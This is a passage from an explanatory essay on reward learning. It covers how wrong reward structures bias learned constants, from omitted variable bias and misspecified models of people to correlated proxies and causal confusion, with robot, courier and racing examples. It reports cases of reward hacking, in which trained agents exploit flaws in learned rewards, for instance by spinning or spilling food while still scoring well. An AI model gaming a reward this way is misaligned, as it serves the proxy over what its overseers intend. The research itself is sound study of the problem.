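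People responded to the named feature and controlled the other features less tightly. But they interpreted the request in two ways: some showed a comfortable working distance from the laptop, while others moved as far away as they could. Their demonstrations therefore changed the weight in opposite directions. Workload didn't differ significantly between conditions. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred the robot's route and two preferred the request alone. The experimenters always named the correct feature, so the study with people didn't test the detection step.

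### Aiming questions at the gaps

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated runs. The algorithm uses the same diagnosis to set its starting distribution over the weights, called an informed prior. This prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-demonstrated features, allows any weight for neglected ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The algorithm then picks the pair of runs whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is about the neglected features, the pairs tend to differ in those.

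They compared this with a standard method that starts from everything the demonstrations seem to show, including misleading weights for neglected features. The tests covered 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, drawn from the coffee task and a task where the arm carries a utensil past a stove. The informed prior scored 13.0% higher on average after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant features gained less, so much of the benefit probably came from discarding misleading evidence.

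Twelve people then answered questions in the coffee task, with ten questions for each of two neglected features in each of four conditions. Each condition paired the standard or the informed prior with questions that either named the neglected feature or didn't. The informed prior and naming the feature each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both). They helped about equally when used alone, and most when used together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. As before, the algorithm received the correct list of neglected features.

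Naming the feature had a drawback in the simulations. If only one feature was neglected and the simulated person considered only that feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers kept increasing the feature's weight without providing evidence about how to balance it against the others.

### When every candidate is wrong

In both robot studies, the true reward was a weighted sum of the listed features, so the correct completion was always among the candidates. Program synthesis depends on a similar condition. *Sciduction* (2012) calls a structure hypothesis valid if, whenever a correct program exists, at least one correct program has the assumed structure. The method's guarantees hold only if the hypothesis is valid.

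Suppose the condition fails in the garden. The owner objects to the robot crossing wet grass but not dry grass, and the sketch has no feature for wetness. The owner prefers crossing to the five-minute detour on a dry day, so w must be below 0.5, but prefers the detour on a wet day, so w must also be above 0.5. If the algorithm treats answers as exact, no candidate is left, which shows that the sketch is wrong, much as a failure report from Solar-Lezama's solver would.

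If the examples happen to suit the structure, a program can fit them all exactly even though the structure lacks something the task needs. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. The software had no pattern for the word "pictures", but it found a program that fitted every example by checking for six slashes in the address. The program was correct for this list, but it would also count pages in other folders if their addresses had six slashes.

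Algorithms that learn from people usually have to allow for mistakes. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that program synthesis typically assumes correct examples, whereas machine learning tolerates some errors in them. When Gulwani's software can't find a rule that covers all the examples, it checks whether leaving one out would let it find a rule, and asks the user about that example. It caught a user who had typed "Kimberley" for "Kimberly". In the garden example, the same approach could treat a single wet-day answer as a mistake, although that answer is the only evidence of the missing feature.

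The exponential rule never rules out a value of w. Each pair of answers, one from a dry day and one from a wet day, is about 16 times as probable under w = 0.3 as under w = 1. After five pairs, the odds in favour of 0.3 are nearly a million to one, even though w = 0.3 favours the wrong route on every wet day. The probabilities only compare the candidates with each other, and they add up to one even if every candidate fits badly. If w can take any value, it settles just as firmly at 0.5, its pseudo-true value (the value a constant reaches with unlimited data when the structure is wrong).

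Choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't solve this. Two runs that differ only in whether the grass is wet have identical features, so every completion gives each run a 50% chance of being preferred. Asking which is better therefore has zero expected information gain, and the algorithm won't prioritize the question.

The follow-up by Merker and colleagues includes a real example of such a gap. In a kitchen test with a real robot arm carrying a knife, the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass near the stove's edge while the feature still showed a sizable distance. One route might skim a corner of the stove and another stay well clear of its side, both at the same distance from the centre. If the routes also matched on the other features, the algorithm would never present them to a person as a choice.

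## What do the constants turn into when the structure is wrong?

The kitchen robot's sketch had no feature for the distance to the stove's edge, but an algorithm would still return a weight for every feature the sketch did have. As the data grow, these weights settle at particular values, and statisticians worked out decades ago which values those are.

### Pseudo-true values

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Halbert White, Econometrica, 1982) covers the general case. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the constants that make the observed data most probable. White showed that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is wrong, but the limit may differ from the quantity the researcher wanted to know. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes the limit as "the best approximation to the truth".

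"Best" has an exact meaning here. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, define the pseudo-true value θ\* as

θ\* = the θ that minimises KL(g ‖ p(· | θ)), with KL(g ‖ p) = ∫ g(x) log [g(x) / p(x)] dx.

Here g is the real distribution of the data, and p(· | θ) is the distribution that the model predicts with constants θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much worse, on average, the model predicts the data than g does. If the structure is right, some θ brings the divergence to zero, and that θ is the true value. If the structure is wrong, θ\* is only the value that best predicts the kind of data collected.

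The garden example, where one weight w covers both wet and dry grass, shows this dependence on the data. Suppose the owner always takes the five-minute detour on wet days and always crosses on dry ones. Under the exponential rule, the predicted share of detours is 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10w)), and the best fit makes this equal to the share of wet days. The earlier value of 0.5 therefore holds only if half the days are wet. If one day in four is wet, w is 0.39, and if three in four are wet, it is 0.61. A robot with a weight of 0.39 crosses the lawn every day, and a robot with 0.61 never does. The weather during data collection has determined w, which the designer would read as a measure of how much the owner minds a metre of trampled grass.

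Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found the same dependence in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward. They proved that DPO still amounts to fitting a reward, restricted to rewards the network can express. If the true reward isn't among them, the result depends on how often people compared each pair of answers.

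Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, while C's stays at zero. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the fit correctly raises A above C. But this also pushes B, the best answer, below both, and the model's average reward falls below what it was before training. If most comparisons are between A and B instead, the fit correctly puts B above A but wrongly puts A below C. Both errors remain even with unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the method assumes. A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, so its errors needn't be this crude, but it still can't set the score of every possible answer independently.

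### How a constant absorbs a missing feature

For weighted sums, simple algebra gives the pseudo-true value. Let the true reward be w·f + v·z, where f is the list of features in the sketch, z is the list of quantities it leaves out, and w and v are their weights. Suppose that in the data the missing quantities roughly follow the listed ones, so that z ≈ Γf. Γ is a table of numbers that gives the amount of each missing quantity that comes with one unit of each listed feature. Then

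w·f + v·z ≈ w·f + v·(Γf) = (w + Γᵀv)·f.

The sketch contains only f, so the fit returns w + Γᵀv. Each learned weight is the feature's own weight plus a share of the weights of the missing features, z, which is called absorption. If the algorithm minimises squared error on numerical scores, this formula is exact, with Γf as the best linear prediction of z. If the examples are comparisons, the formula is exact when z equals Γf and approximate otherwise.

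On a new run, the learned reward differs from the true one by

(w + Γᵀv)·f − (w·f + v·z) = v·(Γf − z).

However large v is, the error is zero on any run where the missing quantities have the same relation to the listed ones as they did in the data. It appears only when the agent's behaviour departs from that relation.

Consider a courier robot whose true reward for a trip is

10 − minutes − 4 × near-misses.

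The designer has no sensor for near-misses but can count hard brakings, so the sketch is 10 − minutes − ?? × hard brakings. The recorded trips contain one near-miss for every two hard brakings. Braking has no weight in the true reward, so w = 0, and with v = −4 and Γ = ½ the learned weight is −2. With 2 in place of the ??, the sketch matches the true reward on every recorded trip, with no residual.

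| Trip | Minutes | Hard brakings | Near-misses | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical recorded trip | 10 | 4 | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Optimised trip | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −11 |
| Careful trip | 11 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

On the optimised trip, the robot swerves around pedestrians without slowing down. The learned reward overrates this trip by −4 × (0 − 3) = 12 points and underrates the careful trip by 2, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. The careful robot loses points for braking that may have prevented an accident. Training on the learned reward pushes the robot toward trips like the optimised one, because the robot can avoid the braking penalty and still have near-misses.

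The number 2 doesn't look suspicious. A reviewer might assume that hard braking damages parcels or wears out the brakes, and more trips of the same kind would confirm the value.

The learned constant is still useful on ordinary trips. A designer who knew that braking in itself does no harm might set its penalty to zero, which is its correct weight. The typical trip would then score 0 instead of −8, and the reward would not count any of the near-misses in the data. Learning the penalty removes that error, but it doesn't help outside the data. Even with a penalty of zero, the optimised trip scores 1 and the careful trip scores −1, which is the wrong order, and the learned penalty widens the gap.

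Statisticians call this effect omitted variable bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version that doesn't depend on straight-line relations. Suppose the outcome is the sum of an effect f_X of the inputs X and an effect f_Z of omitted quantities Z. The function of X with the smallest squared error is then

f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X],

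that is, the true effect of the inputs plus whatever part of the omitted effect the inputs can predict. A more flexible formula for combining the listed features therefore wouldn't save the courier. A neural network with minutes and brakings as its inputs would absorb the near-misses just as the single weight did.

In simulations with artificial images, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that the bias remained as the training set grew and was larger when the omitted quantity mattered more. They also describe a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is correlated with sex for social reasons, and sex is visible in a scan, so the network assigns a higher probability of misuse to any brain that looks male.

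The bias disappears only if the inputs carry no information about the omitted effect. In the courier's case, trips with many hard brakings would have no more near-misses than other trips. The braking weight would stay at zero, and trips with the same number of minutes and brakings would have different true rewards, which the designer could see as scatter around the fit. An omission is therefore easiest to notice when it doesn't bias the constants, and hardest when a listed feature can fully stand in for it.

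### Calibrated constants in scientific models

Scientists often write equations for a heart, a climate or a chemical reaction by hand and then fit the unknown constants to measurements. These constants usually represent physical quantities, so researchers can check whether the fit recovers them.

Lei and colleagues studied models of heart muscle cells. With each beat, the voltage across the cell's membrane rises and falls as charged atoms flow through several kinds of channel. For each current, a model has an equation and a constant, called the conductance, that sets the current's maximum size. Lei and colleagues treated one published model as the truth and used it to generate artificial recordings with a little noise. They then fitted eight conductances in a second published model to five beats of this data, at one beat per second. The second model had the same currents as the first, but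 its equations for five of them were somewhat different. For four of the five, the difference looked small.

The fit would have counted as excellent with real data. The fitted model also accurately predicted the cell's behaviour at two beats per second, a test that researchers in the field commonly use as evidence for such models. Its intended use was to predict the effect of a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current. In the true model, the drug made the voltage take slightly longer to return to rest, but in the fitted model the voltage never returned to rest.

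None of the eight fitted conductances was close to its true value. Two had reached the lower limit of the search, a tenth of the fitted model's original values, and would have gone lower without it. The fitted values were compensating for errors in the equations instead of describing channels. The stated uncertainty didn't reveal the problem because it was very narrow. Two hundred predictions with different plausible constants were all wrong, and their curves were too close together to tell apart.

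As a control, Lei and colleagues fitted the true model to the same recordings. They recovered values very close to the true constants and predicted the drug's effect almost perfectly, so the recordings contained enough information.

They also searched for every set of constants that came within 10% of the original recordings, and found 1,079. Of these, 990 (92%) also passed the usual validation test at two beats per second, but only 80 (7%) passed the drug test, and 70 passed both. The best set for the original recordings had an error of 1.6% on them, while the best all-round set had an error of 4.5%. A modeller who picks the closest fit would therefore miss the constants that work for the drug, and would need data on the drug to identify the 70 sets worth keeping.

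More data of the same kind would have made matters worse by narrowing the uncertainty around the wrong constants. In most cases the variance of a fitted constant shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whether or not the structure is right. If the structure is wrong, the range narrows around the pseudo-true value, and the true value can lie far outside it. The range describes how precisely the data determine the best completion of this structure. Repeating the search doesn't expose the error either. In a separate test with two wrong models of a single channel, the optimiser arrived at almost the same constants from every starting point. Lei and colleagues point out that a correct model would yield the same constants from any sufficiently informative experiment, whereas fitting a wrong one produces a different compromise for each.

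Sargsyan, Huan and Najm show the narrowing in a simpler case in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2019). They fitted an exponential growth curve to data from a curve that levels off. As they added data points, the uncertainty band around the fitted curve narrowed until it no longer covered the gap between the curve and the data. Anyone who plotted the two would notice the misfit, but the courier's designer has no such gap to see.

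Misread constants can matter even if nobody uses the model for predictions. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors*, Spitieris and Steinsland (2022) use a simple blood-flow model with two constants, the elasticity of the arteries and their resistance. Doctors can't measure these directly, and both help to explain high blood pressure. Because the model is simplified, they expect biased estimates unless they add a discrepancy term for what it leaves out. Without that term, a doctor might mistake a fault in the equations for stiff arteries, much as the courier's designer might mistake near-misses for worn brakes.

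These studies don't involve rewards, and most of their data are artificial. The artificial data strengthen the evidence, because the researchers knew the true constants and could see how far the fitted ones had moved. But unlike a heart cell, an agent in training changes its behaviour to suit the model, which makes departures from the original data more likely.

### When the error is in the model of the person

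An algorithm that learns from people needs a model of how they choose, and designers write that model too. If the model is wrong, fitting can shift the reward's constants to compensate, even when the list of features is complete.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied a robot's mistakes about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper compared both packs, it infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

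The mistake enters through the denominator of the exponential rule. For a demonstration c and reward constants θ,

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′)),

where r_θ(c) is the reward of c, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and the sum runs over all options c′ in the choice set C. The demonstrator never states this set, so the robot has to assume one. If the person does something that isn't in it, the robot can tell that the assumption was wrong. Otherwise it has no such sign.

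Freedman and colleagues simulated the consequences in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. The reward had weights for lava, for reaching the goal and for each step taken, and the true weights were always among the candidates. The person gave the best demonstration available to them. For each kind of mistake, the researchers ran 24 trials and measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

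| Robot's assumed options, compared with the real ones | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Some even helped. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the real one. Swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Real people's blind spots are unlikely to have the symmetry of these random trials.

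The last row contains a few very bad cases, with regret of up to 24.7. In one illustration, the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains this route and several others, all shorter and with less lava. The person's route is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that they like lava and long routes. This inference is the opposite of the truth, even though all the features are correct.

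A more realistic case used a fifth grid world. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because that is what the word "goal" suggests, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. This one small difference in how the two interpreted the task led to a regret of 0.666.

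Other mistakes about people have similar effects. The Bradley–Terry model is the exponential rule for a choice between two options. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), its estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data if the people comparing the options pay different amounts of attention. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines a learner that sees only part of each situation and fills in the rest from imperfect beliefs. The paper's upper bound on the error in the learned weights has three terms. More comparisons reduce only the first, which shrinks with the square root of their number. The second comes from a technical adjustment to the fit, and the third is proportional to the error in the beliefs.

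Learning the model of the person along with the reward is a difficult remedy, because behaviour alone generally can't reveal both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann for this. For example, someone who walks through lava may like lava or may be bad at avoiding it. The paper also cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that assuming a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. The errors can be small or large, and the medians of zero in Freedman and colleagues' trials suggest that many are harmless in practice.

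### Tasks that no reward of the chosen form can express

In the courier example, a sensor for near-misses would fix the sketch. But for some tasks, no reward in a whole class will work, whatever features the designer adds about the present moment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning and depend only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows.

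Abel and colleagues considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then always move that way. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

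A smaller example from the same paper has two situations and two actions, and the agent must choose each action exactly once. Suppose the courier needs one signature and can ring at either of two doors, but shouldn't disturb both households. Let ringing at the first door earn a and ringing at the second earn b. Ringing only at the first must be better than not ringing at all, so a must be positive, and by the same reasoning so must b. But then ringing at both doors earns a + b, which is more than ringing at either alone, so no values of a and b work.

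An algorithm would still return values for the constants. If half the demonstrators ring only at the first door and half only at the second, each door gets a ring half the time. The exponential rule fits this best with a = b = 0, which makes all four plans equally good, including the two that no demonstrator followed. Anyone reading the constants would conclude that signatures don't matter.

Adding memory fixes this case. If the situation includes a record of whether the courier already has a signature, the reward can be positive for the first ring and negative for the second. Reward machines and Zhou and Li's reward programs can keep such records, if the designer thinks of the right thing to record.

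To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their tasks at random, so these proportions are weak evidence about real tasks, but they show that the problem isn't limited to a few contrived puzzles. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who learns constants in one environment and reuses them in another can therefore run into a structural error that neither environment has on its own.

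They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. Like Solar-Lezama's solver, the algorithm needs a full specification, here a complete description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, so a few demonstrations aren't enough.

In 2023, Bowling and colleagues established exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains, preferences over policies must satisfy five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for describing choices as maximizing an expected number, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that designers should ask whether these conditions suit their goal. A reward can't represent two outcomes as incomparable, or represent two values that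 have no common measure.

Suppose the courier's owner would never accept a near-miss, however much time it saved. The sketch now includes near-misses, with a penalty for each one and one point per minute. In the examples, the owner turns down risky shortcuts that would save up to 20 minutes. Any penalty above 20 fits these choices, and an algorithm might return 25. The robot will then accept a near-miss the first time a shortcut saves half an hour. The 25 mostly reflects the largest time saving in the examples, but the designer may misread it as the number of minutes for which the owner would accept a near-miss, when no such number exists.

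## When does a close fit conceal a wrong structure?

In the courier example, the penalty for hard braking fitted every recorded trip, but the example is invented and its numbers are convenient. Ma and colleagues' re-weighted racing rewards are a less tidy case.

### Re-weighting rewards in Gran Turismo 7

GT Sophy is an agent that races at a superhuman level in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. It learned from a reward that experts had refined over a long time. Ma and colleagues wanted language models to do that work. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents' driving and picked the best agent. A researcher commented on that agent, and GPT-4o revised its reward. They ran the process ten times. All ten final agents stayed within set limits for collisions and time off the track,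 and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

All 200 rewards that the researchers examined had components for progress, collisions and track limits, and 91% had one for smooth driving. Only 59% rewarded clean overtaking, and 3.5% penalized overtaking off the track.

To compare the rewards, Ma and colleagues recorded laps driven by agents saved at every tenth epoch of one 300-epoch training run. Each agent drove one lap against 19 of the game's built-in opponents, starting in tenth place so that it would meet other cars even if it drove badly. Because the agents came from different stages of training, their laps range from clumsy to skilled and are more varied than expert demonstrations.

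One racing study measured how strongly each reward written by GPT-4o correlated with a reference reward on a set of laps, before and after tuning the weights. When the reference was GPT-4o's best reward, the average correlation after tuning was nearly 1, and even rewards that had produced poor agents could match it. When the reference was GT Sophy's reward, tuning also raised the correlation, but a clear gap remained. Tuning the weights therefore can't make every set of components reproduce every reward. It probably worked so well among GPT-4o's rewards because they contained much the same components.

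The retraining experiment used the final reward from the best of the ten runs as the reference. Ma and colleagues picked two other runs at random from those that had ended with poor agents, and tuned the final reward of each. They first adjusted the weights by gradient descent to maximize the correlation with the reference. Because correlation ignores scale, they then multiplied all the weights by the constant that minimized the mean squared difference. For each reward, they used three random seeds and reported the mean finishing place, the seconds in contact with other cars and the seconds off the track.

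Results improved in one case, but in the other, better placings came with more collisions. Ma and colleagues conclude that tuning the weights isn't always enough.

A difference in structure could explain the second case. Some of GPT-4o's collision components subtract points on contact, while others give a steady reward for driving without contact. GT Sophy's reward also has a penalty that depends on an estimate of who was at fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity. Components like these may rise and fall together on ordinary laps but diverge once an agent learns to force its way past. Ma and colleagues describe the rewards by category and don't print the code, so readers can't check this. The cause could also be the remaining mismatch in the weights, or luck in training, since there were only three seeds.

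The second case shows that a near-perfect correlation on varied laps doesn't guarantee equivalent behaviour. Two cases from one car on one track can't show how often this happens. They also don't isolate the cause, because nobody repaired the structure of the second reward and trained on it again. The reference was a reward written by GPT-4o, so matching it perfectly would have reproduced its faults.

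In the same study, across the generated rewards with their original weights, a reward's correlation with GT Sophy's reward had little to do with how well its agents placed (a Pearson correlation of −0.177, where a lower place number is better). These agents had trained for only 300 epochs, a fifth of the full length, and probably few had converged. Even so, choosing a reward by its resemblance to the experts' reward would have been risky.

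### Why a small error on the data doesn't limit the loss

Correlation gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the reward for a car's progress has a standard deviation of 1 point across steps, and a collision subtracts 5 points. In the recorded driving, collisions occur in one step in a thousand, independently of progress. A reward that leaves out collisions still has a correlation of 0.988 with the true reward.

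Suppose an agent trains on the reward that omits collisions. It gains 0.2 points of progress per step by pushing through traffic, but collides on one step in 20. The reward it trains on rises by 0.2 per step, while the true reward falls by 0.045, because 0.2 − 5 × (0.05 − 0.001) = −0.045.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved how much the true reward can fall in such a case. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data, π the new policy, R the true reward and R̃ the reward in use. J is a policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted, σ is the standard deviation of a reward on the data, and r is the correlation between the two rewards there. Then

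[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }.

The left side is the change in true reward. The first term on the right is the improvement the designer can see. The second term multiplies 1 − r², the share of variance that the fit leaves unexplained, by χ², which measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. To calculate χ², we divide the new frequency of each situation-action pair by its old frequency, average these ratios over the new agent's steps, and subtract 1.

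In the collision example, 1 − r² is about 0.024 and χ² is about 2.5, so the second term is about 0.25. This exceeds the visible gain of 0.2, so the theorem allows a loss of about 0.05 standard deviations. The actual loss is 0.044.

If collisions had been a hundred times rarer in the recordings, the correlation would have been 0.9999. But χ² would have been about a hundred times larger, because the agent would have made a much rarer event common. The second term would still be about 0.25, so the possible loss would be the same even though the fit would look far better.

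The theorem requires that the correlation be positive on the data and that the new policy never do anything the old one never did. If the recordings contain no collisions, the theorem gives no limit on the loss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which builds on this work, likewise notes that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward where the old policy never goes, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

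Even where the theorem applies, it may not guarantee any gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the right side of the inequality is never positive. In that environment, a designer who accepts only policies with a guaranteed gain would have to keep the old policy.

Even when the structure is correct, a close fit doesn't guarantee good performance. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They fitted the weights by maximum likelihood and had the agent take the action with the highest estimated reward. For any number of comparisons above one, they can construct a case in which this agent falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. This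 happens because the fit may overrate an action that rarely appears in the comparisons, and the agent then chooses it. If the data cover the good actions well enough, lowering the estimates for rarely compared actions makes the shortfall shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

An agent's poor performance therefore doesn't prove that the structure is wrong. Guarantees of this kind assume the structure is right, so they don't help if it is wrong. For example, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) shows that a cautiously fitted reward protects against reward hacking if the data cover a good policy and the model can express the true reward.

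### Learning a feature that merely accompanies success

A learned reward can also fit the data by relying on something that correlates with success but doesn't cause it, which researchers call causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

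*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of runs in simulated robot tasks. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on, plus irrelevant quantities such as joint angles. The researchers then trained some agents on the learned reward and others on the true one.

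| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failed agents higher than the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards and not in the agents' training. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. Runs with a high true reward had slightly higher joint speeds in the training data, and the network had learned a small positive effect of speed. This hardly mattered on the recorded runs, but a spinning arm moves so fast that the effect outweighed everything else in the reward.

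The feeding robot moved its spoon toward the patient's mouth and then continued behind the head. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where reducing the signed distance to the mouth brings the spoon closer. Behind the head, the signed distance is negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves away.

Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching agents, and performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. This supports having a person write the structure, since a person would be unlikely to include joint speed. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because any sensible list of inputs would include the distance to the mouth, and the mistake was in how that distance affected the reward. If a designer mistakenly writes the signed distance into a sketch, an algorithm can fit its weight to such data without any sign of a problem.

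### Omitted quantities and narrow data

The absorption formula from the previous section implies that an omission is hardest to see when a listed feature can stand in for the missing quantity. Tien and colleagues tested an omission by removing the food from the reward's inputs in the feeding task. The reward could still measure the spoon's position, but not whether any food reached the patient. Agents succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 97% when the reward could measure the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. As the formula would suggest, the network gave more weight to the distance it could still measure. It also gave more weight to a joint angle and parts of the robot's movement that did not affect the true reward.

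However, this omission made the fit to the training data noticeably worse. Tien and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one using EPIC, which measures how much two rewards differ on a chosen set of situations. On the training data, the distance was 0.684 when the learned reward left out the food and 0.165 when it included it. The spoon's position was evidently a poor substitute for the food, so the reward without the food already disagreed with the true one before any agent trained. A designer without the true reward couldn't have calculated these distances, but when the match on the training data is poor, there is at least an error there to detect.

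In other experiments, choosing the reward that fit the training data better would have been a mistake. When the simulated person made occasional errors, the learned reward was closer to the true one on the training data than a reward learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour of the trained agents (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network also brought the learned reward closer on the training data but left it further away on the trained agents' behaviour.

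Preparing an agent for the worst weights doesn't protect it against an omitted feature. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, one version of the method does this, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features. It did very well when the true reward used those features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included others, such as the political cost of a lockdown in a simulated pandemic. A version that made no assumption about the features lost little.

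More data of the same kind helps in some tasks but not others. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in the feeding task but stayed at about 1% in the scratching task. The compared runs all came from one expert agent with varying amounts of random error, so adding more of them did little to cover the strange behaviour that a learned reward might encourage.

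Data can also be narrow because the reward and the agent developed together. Many methods keep collecting judgments on the current agent's behaviour, so they correct each fault in the reward soon after the agent finds it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used rewards learned this way to train new agents from scratch. Earlier work had judged such methods by the good performance of the original agents, but the rewards could fail when used to train new ones. A new agent may enter situations that the first one had stopped entering or had never reached.

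### More holes, and holes inside conditions

A sketch with enough holes can fit almost anything. For example, a weighted sum with as many independent features as recorded scores can match every score exactly, whatever the scores mean. This doesn't explain the high correlations in Gran Turismo, because those rewards had only a handful of weights and the laps contained far more time steps.

Learned constants inside conditions are harder to check than learned weights. Suppose a racing reward subtracts points whenever the gap to the next car is smaller than a learned threshold. In the recorded laps, cars either touched or stayed at least 3 metres apart, so every threshold between 0 and 3 metres gives the same rewards on those laps. If the algorithm returns 0.4, the agent can follow other cars at half a metre without a penalty. By contrast, changing a weight changes the score of every lap in which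 its feature varies, so those laps provide at least some evidence about the weight.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) measures this risk in program synthesis by counting the programs that fit all the examples but break the requirement. It calls this count the potential for overfitting and proves that allowing more kinds of program never reduces it for the same examples. It also proves that, with a rich enough set of programs, some tasks leave wrong candidates whichever examples one picks, up to a given number of examples.

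They then gave five synthesis tools 180 tasks with six sets of allowed expressions, from simple equalities to general integer arithmetic. With richer sets, every tool failed on some tasks it had solved with a simpler set. This was partly because there was more to search. But for one tool, 27% of the runs that became slower also needed more counterexamples, which indicates that it was proposing more programs that fitted by accident. On one task, it needed 19 rounds with a modest set of expressions and 88 with the richest.

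These tools had a checker, so a program that fitted by accident only led to another round. With a reward sketch, the designer may use the first completion that fits by accident. The comparison is loose, because Padhi and colleagues varied whole expressions rather than numbers in a fixed sketch. But it shows why adding conditions to a sketch may not fix a structural error. The set with only equalities couldn't solve that task at all, so a set can also be too limited. A richer sketch is more likely to contain a correct completion, but it also contains more wrong ones that the examples can't rule out.

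### Misfit that looks like human error

A wrong structure can also make a person look careless. Suppose the garden owner answers many questions in which the sketch scores one route 1 point higher than the other. The owner chooses the higher-scoring route in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the grass is wet, and the owner correctly chooses the other route.

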